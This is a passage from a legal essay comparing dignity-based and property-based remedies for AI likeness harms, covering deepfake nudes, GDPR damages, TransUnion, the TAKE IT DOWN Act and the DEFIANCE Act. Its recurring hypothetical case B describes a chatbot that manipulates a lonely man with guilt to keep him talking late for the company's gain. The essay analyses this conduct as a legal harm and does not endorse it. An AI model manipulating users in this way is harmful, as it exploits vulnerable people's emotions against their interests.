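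They support their case with a recent German judgment. A Berlin court held that a YouTube channel had violated the well-known dubbing actor Manfred Lehmann's right to his own voice by using an AI imitation of it. It did not matter that a computer had produced the sound, because many listeners would assume that Lehmann had approved the videos. His position was very close to that of the actor in case C, and he won without owning his voice as property. But the judgment was against the person who ran the channel, so it is weaker evidence that personality rights work quickly against platforms, which is the problem the Danish bill addresses.

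### Signing it away

If people can sell the right to their own likeness, they can lose control over how it is used. A young actor who needs the work may sign a contract that lets a studio use his voice "in all media now known or later devised", and discover twenty years later that this includes cloning it. If he has transferred the right completely, he may need the studio's permission to license his own voice, and the studio can use it to advertise things he despises. An app could put the same clause in its terms of service, which few users read.

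A further risk is that creditors could seize the right. In 2006 Fred Goldman asked a California court to transfer O. J. Simpson's right of publicity to him. A civil jury had found Simpson liable for the death of Goldman's son, and Simpson had not paid most of the damages. The judge refused, but if the request had succeeded, other creditors could have tried to take the publicity rights of actors who fell behind on a loan.

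The Danish drafters tried to limit this danger. Consent to an imitation must be voluntary, specific and informed, and the person can withdraw it at any time for future publications. The draft also keeps section 73a out of the collective licences that Danish law allows for music and other works, because personal characteristics are so closely linked to the person. But if the consent was part of a contract, general contract law governs the consequences of withdrawal, so an actor who changes his mind might owe the studio money. Verfassungsblog contrasts the new right with traditional personality rights, which people cannot transfer, but the draft's consent rules make section 73a look less like ownership than its place in the Copyright Act suggests.

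### Prices and fame

Damages based on market value favour people whose faces already sell. In the example of the $1 million filter, suppose a court awards each of the 10,000 victims a licence fee of $50, which may be generous for someone unknown to advertisers. Even if every victim recovers, the company pays only $500,000, so it has no financial reason to install the filter. But if one of the victims is a film star who can charge $2 million, the company's cheapest response is to block requests for pictures of stars and keep accepting requests for pictures of everyone else.

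Goodyear accepts that a right limited to commercial uses in effect protects the rich and famous, which is one reason he would drop the limit. That change would let the nurse sue, but it would not raise the market price of her face. To award her more than that price, legislators would have to set damages on some other basis, such as the fixed minimum sum in some American statutes. A property rule would also help her, since a court order to remove the picture would benefit her as much as it would a film star. The objection is therefore much stronger against market damages than against the right to refuse.

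### Likeness after death

In American law, the clearest practical difference between the two approaches is what happens after a person dies. Privacy claims usually end at death, but many states let heirs inherit the right of publicity. California protects it for 70 years after death and Indiana for 100. Germany lets heirs inherit the financial side of a person's rights in their likeness, as in the Marlene Dietrich case.

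The Danish draft would protect everyone for 50 years after the year of their death, whether or not their likeness was ever worth money. The ministry gives non-commercial reasons for this, namely that imitations of the dead can hurt their families and that people can use them to spread false information.

An inheritable right can carry out a dead person's wishes. The comedian Robin Williams left his likeness to a charitable foundation and barred its use for 25 years after his death. But heirs who need money may use the right to license advertisements that the dead person would have refused.

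Heirs may have to pay tax on the right. When Michael Jackson died, his estate valued his name and likeness at $2,105, while the US tax authority first valued them at $434 million. In 2021 a judge settled on about $4.2 million. The case should embarrass supporters of a property right who promise an objective market price, because the experts' valuations differed by more than a factor of a thousand even though Jackson was among the most commercially successful performers in history.

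Scholars disagree about how long such a right should last. Goodyear cites Anita Allen and Jennifer Rothman, who see good reasons for a limited right after death but warn that it should not unduly restrict the living. Biographers and film-makers, for example, have to portray real people, many of whom have died. A term of fifty years after death seems long if the purpose is to spare the family, because the person's children may also have died by then.

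### Where the two approaches agree

*Privacy in Atlantis* (2004), by the legal scholars Jerry Kang and Benedikt Buchner, is a dialogue set in an imaginary country that is deciding how to protect personal information. One side treats the information as something people can trade, and the other treats control over it as part of human dignity. They agree on more than either side expected once they discuss particular rules instead of principles.

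Their subject was data, but the same exercise works for a likeness:

| Rule | Market reason | Dignity reason |
|---|---|---|
| Others need the person's permission | An app can ask her more cheaply than she can search for every app | She decides what others may do with her likeness |
| Consent must be specific and informed | A buyer who hides the planned use pays the wrong price | She has not agreed to something she did not know about |
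| The publisher must prove consent | The publisher can easily keep a record | She should not have to defend a right she never gave up |
| Old contracts do not cover new technology | Nobody could price voice cloning in 1995 | Nobody could freely agree to it in 1995 |

A government could adopt all four rules without deciding whether the nurse owns her face, and the Danish draft already contains versions of the first three. Supporters of the market approach can reach the same rules without a theory of human worth if they accept that people bargain badly when they lack information, and that an unwanted use is a loss even if no money changes hands.

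The two sides still disagree about informed, fairly priced sales. Suppose an adult performer with a good lawyer sells a company the permanent right to make AI nude pictures of her for $2 million. Five years later she becomes a teacher and wants the company to stop. A consistent supporter of markets would hold her to the contract, since she understood it and was paid fairly, and would tell her to buy the right back. A supporter of dignity would let her forbid new pictures, as the Paris court let Dumas withdraw his consent, but would then have to decide how much of the $2 million she should return.

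## Proving a harm that left no financial trace

Someone who asks a court for money usually has to show what the violation did to her, whether her claim rests on dignity or on property. The actor in case C can produce old invoices. The nurse in case A has a screenshot and her own account of how she feels, and the lonely man in case B has a chat history showing that he stayed up late. US federal courts and the Court of Justice of the European Union have had to decide whether evidence like this is enough, mostly in disputes about personal data. The same tests will apply to many claims against AI companies.

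### The wrong name on a credit report

The U.S. Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) began at a Nissan dealership. Sergio Ramirez and his wife had chosen a car and agreed on a price when the dealer ran a credit check. The salesman then refused to sell to Ramirez because his name was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car instead, and he cancelled a trip to Mexico.

The alert came from TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, which compared customers' first and last names with a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It didn't check dates of birth, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people who shared a name with someone on the list. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 of them, under a statute that requires credit agencies to take reasonable steps to keep their reports accurate. The statute also lets claimants recover statutory damages,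 a sum fixed by law, without proving the size of their loss. The jury awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 to punish the company. The total was more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million.

The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that most of these people could not claim damages in federal court. To have standing there, a claimant must, among other things, have suffered a concrete injury. Congress can create a right and allow people to sue over it, but the majority held that a violation of that right is not in itself a concrete injury. Physical and financial harms easily qualify. An intangible harm can qualify if it has a "close relationship" to one that American courts have traditionally accepted as a reason to sue. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, gave damage to reputation, disclosure of private information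 and intrusion on seclusion as examples.

During the seven months the case covered, TransUnion sent the reports of 1,853 people, including Ramirez, to businesses. The court compared their injury to defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. TransUnion objected that its alerts were technically true because they mentioned only a "potential match", but the court answered that the historical comparison did not have to be exact. These people did not have to show that anyone had refused them a loan, or even that they were upset.

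The other 6,332 people had the same alert in their files, but nobody proved that TransUnion had sent it to a business in those months. Kavanaugh compared the alert to an insulting letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer. The claimants replied that TransUnion might have sent the reports out at any time. He answered that a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely was at risk, but has nothing to claim damages for. He also pointed out that many of the 6,332 would first learn of their supposed injury when a cheque arrived. Excluding them would cut the total from $40 million to about $9 million, at the reduced rate of about $4,900 each.

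This decision gives only limited support to the view that only measurable loss should count. The court required concrete harm but not financial harm, and accepted that defamation can cause real harm that is hard to quantify. It also distinguished between remedies. A claimant who faces a serious and imminent risk of harm may be able to get an injunction, even if the risk alone would not entitle her to damages.

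### Why four judges disagreed

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by the court's three liberal members, argued that the majority had the history wrong. For centuries, courts had distinguished between duties owed to one person and duties owed to the whole community. A landowner who sued over a trespass had only to show the trespass, as the Jacques later did in Wisconsin, while someone who complained that a neighbour had overgrazed the common land also had to show that it had damaged him. The first Congress applied the same idea to copyright, a right it had newly created, letting holders claim fixed sums without proving a financial loss. TransUnion owed its duty of accuracy to each person it reported on, so Thomas thought each of them could sue.

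In a separate dissent, Justice Elena Kagan accepted that there must be a real harm but thought courts should nearly always defer to Congress about what counts as one. She also questioned why it was "so speculative" that a company that sells credit reports would sell one.

Kavanaugh's main reply to Thomas was that Congress could get around any limit by rewording a public duty as a private right. For instance, Congress could give every American a personal right to clean air and $100 from any company that pollutes anywhere in the country. Private lawyers would then enforce the law in general, which is the job of officials who answer to voters.

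This is a serious objection to some possible AI laws. If Congress gave everyone $100 whenever a company released an untested model, the claimants would have little in common with the Jacques. The objection is much weaker against a right over one's own likeness, because a fake picture of the nurse depicts her, not everyone in the country.

Thomas added that TransUnion might gain little from its victory. State courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing, so claimants without a concrete harm can sometimes enforce a federal right there, and the company cannot move the case to a federal court. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021) made the same point to legislators. It also suggested that a privacy law would be less vulnerable to standing challenges if it allowed lawsuits only over actual misuse or disclosure of personal information.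 A law that only required companies to label AI-made pictures would be more vulnerable, since someone shown an unlabelled picture might have suffered no harm that a federal court would recognise.

### What counts as close enough

Solove and Citron, in *Standing and Privacy Harms* (2021), argue that the majority's test is too vague to apply. They ask how close a new harm must be to an old one, and which period of history counts. The majority treated intrusion on seclusion as traditional, but that claim grew out of Warren and Brandeis's 1890 article, and courts widely accepted such privacy claims only in the mid-twentieth century. The credit reporting statute dates from 1970, so it is not obvious why the privacy claim counts as traditional and the statute does not.

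They also point out that a claim for intrusion does not require anyone to pass information on. A man who hides a camera in a bedroom is liable even if he never shows anyone the recording. They ask why the 6,332 people then had to prove that TransUnion had sent out their reports. The majority could answer that a false entry in a file is more like a libel than a hidden camera, and this seems right. But much then depends on the comparison a judge chooses. The victim of a secretly made nude picture would have to show that somebody saw it if the judge compared it to a libel, but not if he compared it to a hidden camera.

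Solove and Citron would rather have courts recognise privacy harms directly. Their article *Privacy Harms*, published in the *Boston University Law Review* in 2022, sorts them into seven types:

- **Physical harms**, such as an attack by a stalker who bought the victim's address.
- **Economic harms**, such as money lost to identity theft.
- **Reputational harms**, such as the damage a false terrorist alert does to someone's good name.
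- **Psychological harms**, which include emotional distress and disturbance, for example by unwanted calls.
- **Autonomy harms**, which include coercion, manipulation, broken expectations and lack of control over one's data.
- **Discrimination harms**, which involve unequal treatment.
- **Relationship harms**, which damage the trust between people.

Most of the nurse's injury falls under reputation and emotional distress, and the lonely man's under manipulation. The list is most useful for showing how inconsistently courts treat the same experience. Citron and Solove report that emotional distress alone is enough for the privacy claims that developed from Warren and Brandeis's article. But in *Federal Aviation Administration v. Cooper* (2012), a pilot who sued over federal agencies' sharing of his HIV status received nothing. He had claimed only for humiliation and distress, and the Supreme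 Court held that the statute he relied on covered only financial loss. A claimant can therefore have a harm concrete enough for standing and still lose because of how Congress worded the remedy.

The typology is weaker where it comes close to listing rights instead of harms. Citron and Solove define harm as something that leaves people or society worse off, but a company can break a promise about someone's data, and so thwart that person's expectations, without making their life any worse. If every broken expectation is a harm, a claimant proves harm whenever she proves a violation, and a separate requirement to prove harm adds nothing. Citron and Solove would accept that result in many cases, because they think harm is often irrelevant to a lawsuit's purpose. Saying so would be clearer than stretching the word "harm".

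### Damage under Article 82

Article 82 of the GDPR gives a right to compensation to anyone who has suffered "material or non-material damage" because of an infringement. In *Österreichische Post*, the case about the man whom the postal company had linked to a political party, European judges ruled that an infringement without damage is not enough, but that even slight damage can count.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026) requires a claimant to prove an infringement, damage, and a causal link between them. She must show that she actually suffered damage beyond the infringement itself. Merely stating that she fears what might happen to her data is not enough, and the national court must check whether the fear is well founded in her circumstances.

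A German court case over a job application tested how these rules deal with humiliation. An employee of Quirin Privatbank, a German bank, told an outsider without permission what salary an applicant had asked for. The applicant worried that the information would reach other employers in his industry. According to heise online's *Job application data breach*, he also felt humiliated that someone else knew his salary negotiations had failed. The first court awarded him €1,000. The appeal court overturned the award because he had not proved a specific harm, but it still ordered the bank not to repeat the disclosure.

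In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that negative feelings such as fear or annoyance can be non-material damage if the claimant shows that the infringement caused them and their negative consequences. A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies injunctive relief and non-material damages under the GDPR* (2025) explains that judges also may not adjust the sum to reflect how badly the company behaved, or reduce it because the claimant already has an injunction. In German law on compensation for violations of the right of personality, by contrast, fault matters and an injunction may make payment unnecessary. A German claimant humiliated by a leak may therefore do better under data protection law than under the right of personality, which judges developed specifically to protect dignity.

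The court did not explain how to prove annoyance. In practice, a claimant might rely on messages she sent to friends at the time, a doctor's note, or changes in her behaviour, such as avoiding the canteen. This puts a calm person at a disadvantage. If the nurse kept working as usual because her patients needed her, a court might find less evidence of damage than if she had gone home in tears, even though the colleague who made the picture had treated her the same way.

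### Harms made to order

Because even slight damage can count, someone might try to incur it on purpose. *Brillen Rottler* concerned a family-run optician in Arnsberg, Germany. In March 2023 a man living in Austria signed up for its newsletter, and 13 days later he asked to see the personal data it held about him, as the GDPR allows. The optician refused, citing reports that he did this systematically to provoke violations and then claim compensation. He demanded €1,000, and the optician asked a court to declare that it owed him nothing.

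The Court of Justice of the European Union gave businesses two defences in March 2026. A company can refuse even a first request if it proves that the person made it to create a claim artificially rather than to check how the company was using his data. Many similar claims against other companies can support this, but only together with other evidence. If he handed over his data to bring about the damage, his own conduct breaks the causal link and he cannot recover compensation. The court left the judges in Arnsberg to decide whether the man had acted in this way.

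The US Chamber of Commerce's lawyers raised a similar concern about lawyers who hunt for technical violations. Kavanaugh's test keeps such claims out of federal court by requiring concrete harm, but it also excludes honest people whose files contained the same mistake. The European court looks at the claimant's motive instead, so honest claimants with slight harms can proceed. But a small company then has to prove a stranger's motive for signing up for its newsletter, which may cost more than paying him.

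### When losing control is enough

Germany's Bundesgerichtshof has made claims easier still. A company that processed user data for a music streaming service kept a copy after the service ended its contract. From November 2022, hackers offered the data, including names, email addresses and genders, for sale on the darknet. One user sued, but the appeal court in Dresden rejected his claim, partly because it held that losing control of data without further consequences was not damage, and partly because earlier leaks had already exposed his email address.

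In November 2025 the Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back. It repeated its view that mere loss of control is itself non-material damage, but the case did not depend on this, because the hackers had also misused the data by offering them for sale. Earlier leaks might reduce the compensation but did not rule out a claim. Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026), a law firm's strongly critical analysis of the ruling, objects that the Court of Justice had said only that loss of control can cause damage. On that reading, the user would still have to prove that the loss harmed him, for example by making him afraid of fraud.

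*Brillen Rottler*, decided a month after that analysis, contains language that supports both sides. The Court of Justice wrote that EU legislators meant to include mere loss of control in the concept of damage, even if nobody misused the data. But it also repeated that the claimant must show he "actually suffered" damage distinct from the infringement. The two statements are compatible if loss of control is an event the claimant can prove separately from the infringement, such as a stranger obtaining his data. A company that forgets to update its records, for example, breaks the rules without causing its customers to lose control of their data.

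In a case against Meta, a regional court in Erfurt asked whether a mere loss of control, even for a short time, is damage, according to EUR-Lex's *Case C-273/25, Erser* (2025). Clyde & Co still listed the case as pending in February 2026.

### How much these claims are worth

The sums are small. In an earlier case about data that strangers had copied from Facebook profiles, the Bundesgerichtshof suggested about €100 for loss of control alone. The applicant in the Quirin case won €1,000 and then lost it on appeal.

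Thomas Bindl, a German citizen, received €400 from the European Commission because an EU website sent his IP address, which identifies an internet connection, to Meta in the United States without proper safeguards. He had used the site's "Sign in with Facebook" button to register for a conference. Reuters' *EU Court fines EU for breaching own data protection law* describes the award as the first of its kind against the EU. The General Court, which hears cases against EU institutions, reasoned that the transfer had left him uncertain about what was happening to his data. It applied a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the rules on damage are very similar.

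The award was not final, as the appeal was still open in November 2025. LexisNexis' *CJEU admits Meta to EU–US data transfer appeals* (2025) reported that the Court of Justice had allowed Meta to support the Commission on appeal, because the outcome could affect the company's own data transfers.

A payment of €100 gives one person little reason to hire a lawyer, but many such payments can be a large threat to a company. A leak that affects a million people costs the company €100 million if all of them claim, but €1 million if only one in a hundred does. How easily people can join a claim therefore matters at least as much to the company as whether judges award €100 or €400.

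### A false accusation with one reader

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia state court rejected radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim even though the harmful words had reached somebody. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely answered that Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun rights organisation. The journalist doubted the answer, checked it, and never published it.

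The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, having seen the same warnings about errors, would not have taken the answer as fact. It also held that Walters had not shown the fault that defamation law requires, and that he could not recover damages. Walters acknowledged that he had suffered no actual loss. Defamation law sometimes presumes harm when the accusation is serious enough, but the court found that the evidence had rebutted any such presumption. He could not get punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

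Unlike Kavanaugh's letter in a drawer, the chatbot's statement about Walters did reach a reader, but that one reader didn't believe it. The result is reasonable for Walters, but it is less reassuring as a general rule for chatbots, which usually give each answer to one person in private. If a chatbot told 500 employers that a job applicant had embezzled money, each of them might quietly choose someone else. Only the company could search its records for his name, so the applicant would have no way of finding out who had read the accusation or believed it.

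The ruling is also hard to apply to degrading pictures. An accusation of theft harms Walters only if someone at least half believes it. The nurse's colleagues all know that an app made the picture of her, but it still degrades her.

### The nurse and the lonely man in court

If a US federal statute let people sue over nudification and manipulative chatbots, claimants would still need standing. In Europe, claimants could rely on the GDPR, since a picture of a recognisable person and a record of someone's chats are both personal data.

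| Situation | US federal court | EU data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse knows that colleagues shared the picture | Probably a concrete harm | Damage, if she proves distress or a loss of reputation |
| Colleagues share it and she does not know | Probably a concrete harm | No distress, but perhaps damage to reputation or loss of control |
| The maker looks at it once and deletes it | Probably no concrete harm | Doubtful, and the GDPR may not apply |
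| The chatbot keeps the man up with guilt | Doubtful, unless he can show harm to his health | Damage is possible, but he must first prove an infringement |

Under the American test, publishing the picture injures the nurse even if she learns of it a year later or never does. Kavanaugh did not ask whether the 1,853 people knew that businesses had seen their alerts. The same test excludes the deleted picture, which closely resembles the letter in the drawer. She might compare it to a hidden camera instead, but her colleague did not spy on her; he used a photograph that the hospital had published.

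In Europe, the nurse may have trouble finding the right defendant. The GDPR does not cover what people do purely for personal or household purposes. This exemption probably protects the man who made a picture at home and deleted it, and courts could disagree about whether it covers a closed group chat among colleagues. It does not protect the company that runs the app, so she may have a better claim against the company than against the user. She would have to show that the company itself broke the GDPR, for example by processing her photograph without a lawful reason.

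The lonely man has a harder time in both systems. An American judge would look for an old wrong that resembles what the chatbot did, such as unwanted phone calls. Citron and Solove describe how federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether an unwanted text message is a concrete harm. One court found that a single message was only a momentary annoyance, while another compared its buzzing to the ringing of an unwanted call. The comparison fits the man less well because he opened the app himself and enjoys much of the conversation. In Europe, his lost evenings and his annoyance could count as damage, but manipulation is not in itself a breach of data protection law. If the company handled his data lawfully, he gets nothing under Article 82.

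He also has to prove causation. The company can say that he stayed because he was lonely and would have stayed without the message. Citron and Solove quote the legal scholar Shaun Spencer's warning that it may be impossible to show that a manipulative message caused the harm, because people respond so differently. This is probably too pessimistic for chatbots, because the man's chat history records when he said good night, what the chatbot answered and how long he stayed. If the company tested the message on half its users before adopting it, it also knows, to the minute, how much longer the message made people stay on average. If a court could order the company to hand over that test, it would have better evidence of causation than in most cases about distress.

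### Whether dignity solves the problem

A law based on dignity can still require quite a lot of proof, as the GDPR, which protects fundamental rights, shows. French courts come closest to avoiding questions of proof because they do not require a separate loss, but they still have to choose a sum. German courts that accept loss of control as damage also have to decide whether it is worth €100 or less. In both countries the problem of proof has moved from whether the claimant was harmed to how much she should receive.

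This approach is still worthwhile for harms like the nurse's. It lets a court start from what the colleague did: what the picture shows, how many people received it and how long it stayed in the chat. Phones and servers record all this, whereas the nurse's humiliation leaves a record only if she shows it. She also doesn't have to display her distress to a judge, which fits the idea that the injury is to her standing and not to her mood. The drawback is that courts will sometimes award money to people who hardly minded. Keeping the sums small limits this problem, and a court can award more to a claimant who proves that she suffered worse effects.

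The approach works only if legislators or judges can describe the violation in advance. A sexual picture made without consent is fairly easy to describe. The message that kept the lonely man awake might have been a sentence like "I'll miss you", which a friend could have sent without meaning to manipulate him, so a screenshot proves much less for him than for the nurse.

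## Remedies when there is no financial loss to repay

A judge who accepts that the colleague wronged the nurse must still choose a remedy. If the colleague had broken her car window, the price of a new one would put her back roughly where she was. No payment does that for the picture, so the court or the legislature needs another aim. It can try to stop the wrong, acknowledge it, console her, deter others, or take away what the wrongdoer gained.

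The size of a payment depends on the court's aim. To console the nurse, the court considers how gravely the picture injured her. To deter people like her colleague, it considers how large a payment would dissuade them, which depends partly on how often they get caught. To take away a gain, it needs the wrongdoer's accounts and can ignore the victim's losses. Acknowledging a wrong can cost hardly anything. The Jacques received one dollar as acknowledgement. Japanese courts can order someone who has damaged another person's reputation to publish an apology, although a court-ordered apology is weak evidence of what its author thinks.

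Victims of nudification usually need the picture taken down before they need any other remedy, because a payment a year later doesn't make anyone forget what they saw.

### Removal within 48 hours

The US Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) lets a victim get a picture removed without going to court. She sends the platform a signed request with enough information to find the picture, a short statement that she believes in good faith that she did not consent, and her contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of. She doesn't have to show that the picture cost her anything or upset her, or know who posted it.

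A platform has little reason to refuse a removal request. Congress protected platforms from claims over material they remove in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful. A platform that ignores a valid request risks a penalty of up to $53,088. A cautious company will therefore remove almost everything people report. That helps the nurse, but it also lets people get lawful pictures removed by making false reports.

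The FTC began to enforce this duty on 19 May 2026. Congress told the agency to treat a platform's failure to comply as a violation of a rule against unfair or deceptive practices, so the agency does not have to argue that humiliation is a "substantial injury". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their obligations. The agency then warned 12 companies that offer nudification tools, because they appeared to give people no way to request the removal of images on their sites. According to the FTC's template for these letters, they are not a formal finding of a violation. By early December the agency did not seem to have announced a lawsuit or a fine under the Act.

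The duty that those 12 companies appeared to be breaking requires surprisingly little. A company that charges to digitally undress people in pictures can comply by adding a complaint form and acting on the complaints, while continuing to make the pictures.

Congress also made it a crime to knowingly publish such a fake of an adult without consent, punishable by up to two years in prison. Prosecutors must show that the publisher intended or caused harm, which can be psychological or reputational as well as financial. A reasonable person must also be unable to tell the fake from a real picture. The nurse's colleagues know that an app made hers, but the test seems to concern how the picture looks, so a realistic fake probably still qualifies.

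A convicted publisher must hand over the proceeds to the government and pay restitution to the victim. The restitution follows an older statute on stalking and domestic violence, which covers losses such as therapy, missed wages and legal costs. If the nurse has none of these losses, her colleague could go to prison but owe her no restitution.

The removal duty may also not help her in practice, because her picture is in a group chat. The FTC includes messaging services among the platforms the Act covers, but a company may be unable to see the contents of an encrypted chat. Removing a message also does not necessarily delete copies that colleagues have saved on their phones. She needs an injunction against the colleagues to deal with those copies.

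### Blocking the next copy

Removal achieves little if somebody uploads the same thing again the next day. The higher regional court in Munich (OLG München) dealt with this problem in *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag gegen Hostprovider wegen eines Fakeprofils* (2026). Strangers had set up social media profiles in a professor's name, some with his photograph and place of work. He and another claimant reported the profiles through the hosting company's forms between 27 March and 2 April 2025, and their lawyers sent a warning on 11 April. The company removed the profiles only between 30 April and 6 May, after a lower court ordered it to.

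The judges held that the company must block identical or essentially identical profiles at any web address, not only those listed in the order, without waiting for a new complaint. The company had argued that the order went no further than the listed addresses and that the claimants had nothing left to fear once those profiles were gone. The judges rejected this because users had created the profiles, so the company's assurance that it did not intend to reactivate them gave the claimants little protection, and because new fakes had already appeared several times.

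The Munich judges did not ask the company to check everything before users publish it. A host becomes responsible when it learns of a violation that it can recognise without detailed investigation. Under a 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, a national court can then order it to remove equivalent material too, as long as the host doesn't have to assess each item independently. The judges doubted that the claimants could have obtained a ban on all future fake profiles, but left the question open. A profile could belong to someone with the same name, or use the professor's photograph for satire, and the host would have to work out whether either was the case.

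If the nurse obtained a similar order, it would probably cover a cropped or recoloured copy of her picture. It is less certain to cover a new nude made from a different photograph, since the host would have to decide whether the image shows the same woman. At least she would not have to search for the copies herself. The OLG München judges approved of an earlier Frankfurt decision, in which the court pointed out that victims cannot see posts in closed groups, so only the platform can find them all.

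The professor waited about five weeks for a removal that an American platform has to make within two days. But he could take the company to court himself, whereas an American victim whose request goes unanswered can only complain to the FTC. Victims would be better off with both a short deadline for the first removal and a court order against near-copies.

### Taking the gain

A court that cannot measure the victim's loss may still be able to measure the wrongdoer's profit. Suppose a website earns $200,000 by selling fake nude pictures of an actress and spends $50,000 running the site. If it has to pay her a notional licence fee of $20,000, it keeps $130,000 and has a financial incentive to do it again. If it has to surrender its profits, it pays her $150,000 and keeps nothing. The actress need not have lost money, and the judge doesn't have to imagine her negotiating a licence she would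 never have granted.

It is hard to work out which profits come from the wrong, because the site may also sell pictures of other people and only its owners know what they spent. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill before the US Congress, would address this by dividing the burden of proof. According to *S. 1837*, Legisletter's guide to the bill, the claimant would have to prove only the defendant's gross revenue. The defendant would then have to prove any expenses to deduct and any profit from other sources.

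Surrender of profits does little for the nurse, because her colleague made no money. The company behind the app did, but it may have made only a dollar or less from a single picture. It would lose a significant sum only if thousands of victims claimed together or if the state took the money, as it does from offenders convicted under the Take It Down Act. The remedy works better against the chatbot company in case B, which presumably keeps the lonely man talking because it makes money that way.

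German courts go only part of the way, letting a publisher's profit raise an award without taking all of it.

### A fixed sum for each victim

The DEFIANCE Act's main remedy is a sum that doesn't depend on the victim's loss or the defendant's gain. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks where members of Congress stand, summarises the bill. A person shown in a sexual deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it, asked for and received it, or kept it in order to share it. She would have to show that the defendant knew she had not consented, or recklessly ignored the possibility that she had not. She could then choose to claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead claim her actual damages and the defendant's profits. Labelling the picture as fake would be no defence, which matters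 in case A.

The US bill extends a 2022 law on real intimate pictures, which already sets damages at $150,000. The bill's findings mention interference with victims' work, education, reputation and sense of safety. A fixed sum spares victims from proving each of these harms. It also gives lawyers a reason to take their cases, as would the bill's provision for legal fees.

Suing can make the injury worse, because lawsuits attract attention. In *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, which focuses on English law, Keren-Paz (2025) argues that victims should be able to sue for breach of privacy instead of having to rely on defamation. A woman who sues for defamation may have to argue in court about whether a picture of her body is accurate, which she wants nobody to discuss. The DEFIANCE Act would limit this publicity by letting claimants use a pseudonym and letting judges seal documents.

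A fixed sum treats very different wrongs alike. According to Semblen's summary, a man who made a picture, looked at it once and deleted it would owe $150,000, the same as one who sent it to a whole hospital, although federal courts might reject the claim over the deleted picture for lack of a concrete injury. Legislators could set a low minimum and let judges add to it based on how many people saw the picture and how long it stayed up.

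The bill is not yet law. The Senate passed it unanimously on 13 January 2026, during the uproar over sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company (Bloomberg Law, *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images*, 2026). Paris Hilton, who said that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a House vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026), but the House had still not voted in early December.

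The House has little time to act, because bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January. An earlier version of the bill lapsed this way on 3 January 2025, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Senate passed Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-consensual Edits Act of 2025* (2026). *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, by the campaign group Fight for the Future, warns that supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't act before this Congress ends.

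### What the nurse would receive

The table shows what the nurse might receive for the same picture under five approaches. Each entry applies only if she finds a defendant whom the rule covers, which she often would not.

| Basis of the payment | Amount for the nurse | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Proven economic loss | €0 | Follows from the facts of case A |
| Notional licence fee for an unknown person | €50 | Illustrative |
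| German money compensation | €0 to €5,000 | Illustrative, guided by cases: nothing for the woman in Coburg, about €4,650 per publication for Princess Madeleine |
| GDPR award | €100 to €1,000 | Sums from data cases: €100 suggested for loss of control, €400 for an IP address (under appeal when last reported), €1,000 for a job applicant (overturned) |
| Fixed US damages | $150,000 or $250,000 | Text of the DEFIANCE Act, not yet law |

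The licence fee is the least suitable of these, and in Germany she could not claim it because nobody used the picture commercially. A fee of €50 might be worse than nothing, because it would imply that her colleague underpaid for something he was free to buy.

The German range is uncertain because neither case is much like the nurse's. The Coburg picture was less revealing, and Princess Madeleine's figure is only an average. A court could award more than €5,000 if it took her working life into account, or might award nothing if it regarded a ward as a small audience. She would also have to show that an injunction alone was not enough.

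The GDPR figures come from leaks and careless disclosures, most of which are milder than a nude picture, so she could reasonably ask for more. Her greater problem is that her colleague, the defendant, may be able to argue that he acted for purely personal purposes.

The American sum is 30 times the top of the German range, ignoring the exchange rate, though the nurse would not suffer 30 times as much in Ohio. An award that looks absurdly large as consolation can still be reasonable as deterrence. Under the deterrence formula, $150,000 is the right award for a harm of $5,000 if only one wrongdoer in 30 ever pays. Nobody seems to know what proportion pay in deepfake cases, and the senators chose a round number without that figure.

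### Small sums and large groups

An award of €100 is too small for one person to sue over, but if a leak affects a million people, awards of that size total €100 million. In Germany, the court fees alone can exceed €100, and a claimant who loses also has to pay the other side's lawyer, so whether a claim is worth bringing depends largely on whether the victims can act together.

A 2020 EU directive, which member states have had to apply since June 2023, lets approved organisations, such as consumer associations, sue on behalf of groups, including over breaches of the GDPR. Countries may choose how people become part of the group. Germany requires them to sign up, whereas the Netherlands generally includes residents who do not opt out. At €100 per person, the company would owe €2 million if 2% of the million people affected by the leak signed up, but €100 million if everyone was included by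 default and nobody opted out.

Group claims work best when everyone has suffered similar harm. A million people whose email addresses leaked have all lost control of the same kind of data, and a court can settle their claims with one calculation. The 10,000 people whose pictures went through a nudification app are in very different positions, because some of the pictures reached an employer or a child and others never left the maker's phone. To choose a remedy that properly consoles each victim, a judge would need to hear from all of them.

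A fixed sum would avoid the hearings, but at $150,000 each the total would be $1.5 billion. That may be a fair penalty for a company whose only business is generating nude images of people without their consent. It would be much harder to justify for the maker of a general image generator that failed to block some abusive requests. Legislators who want to allow group claims therefore need to set a much lower fixed sum than they would for a single victim suing a single culprit.

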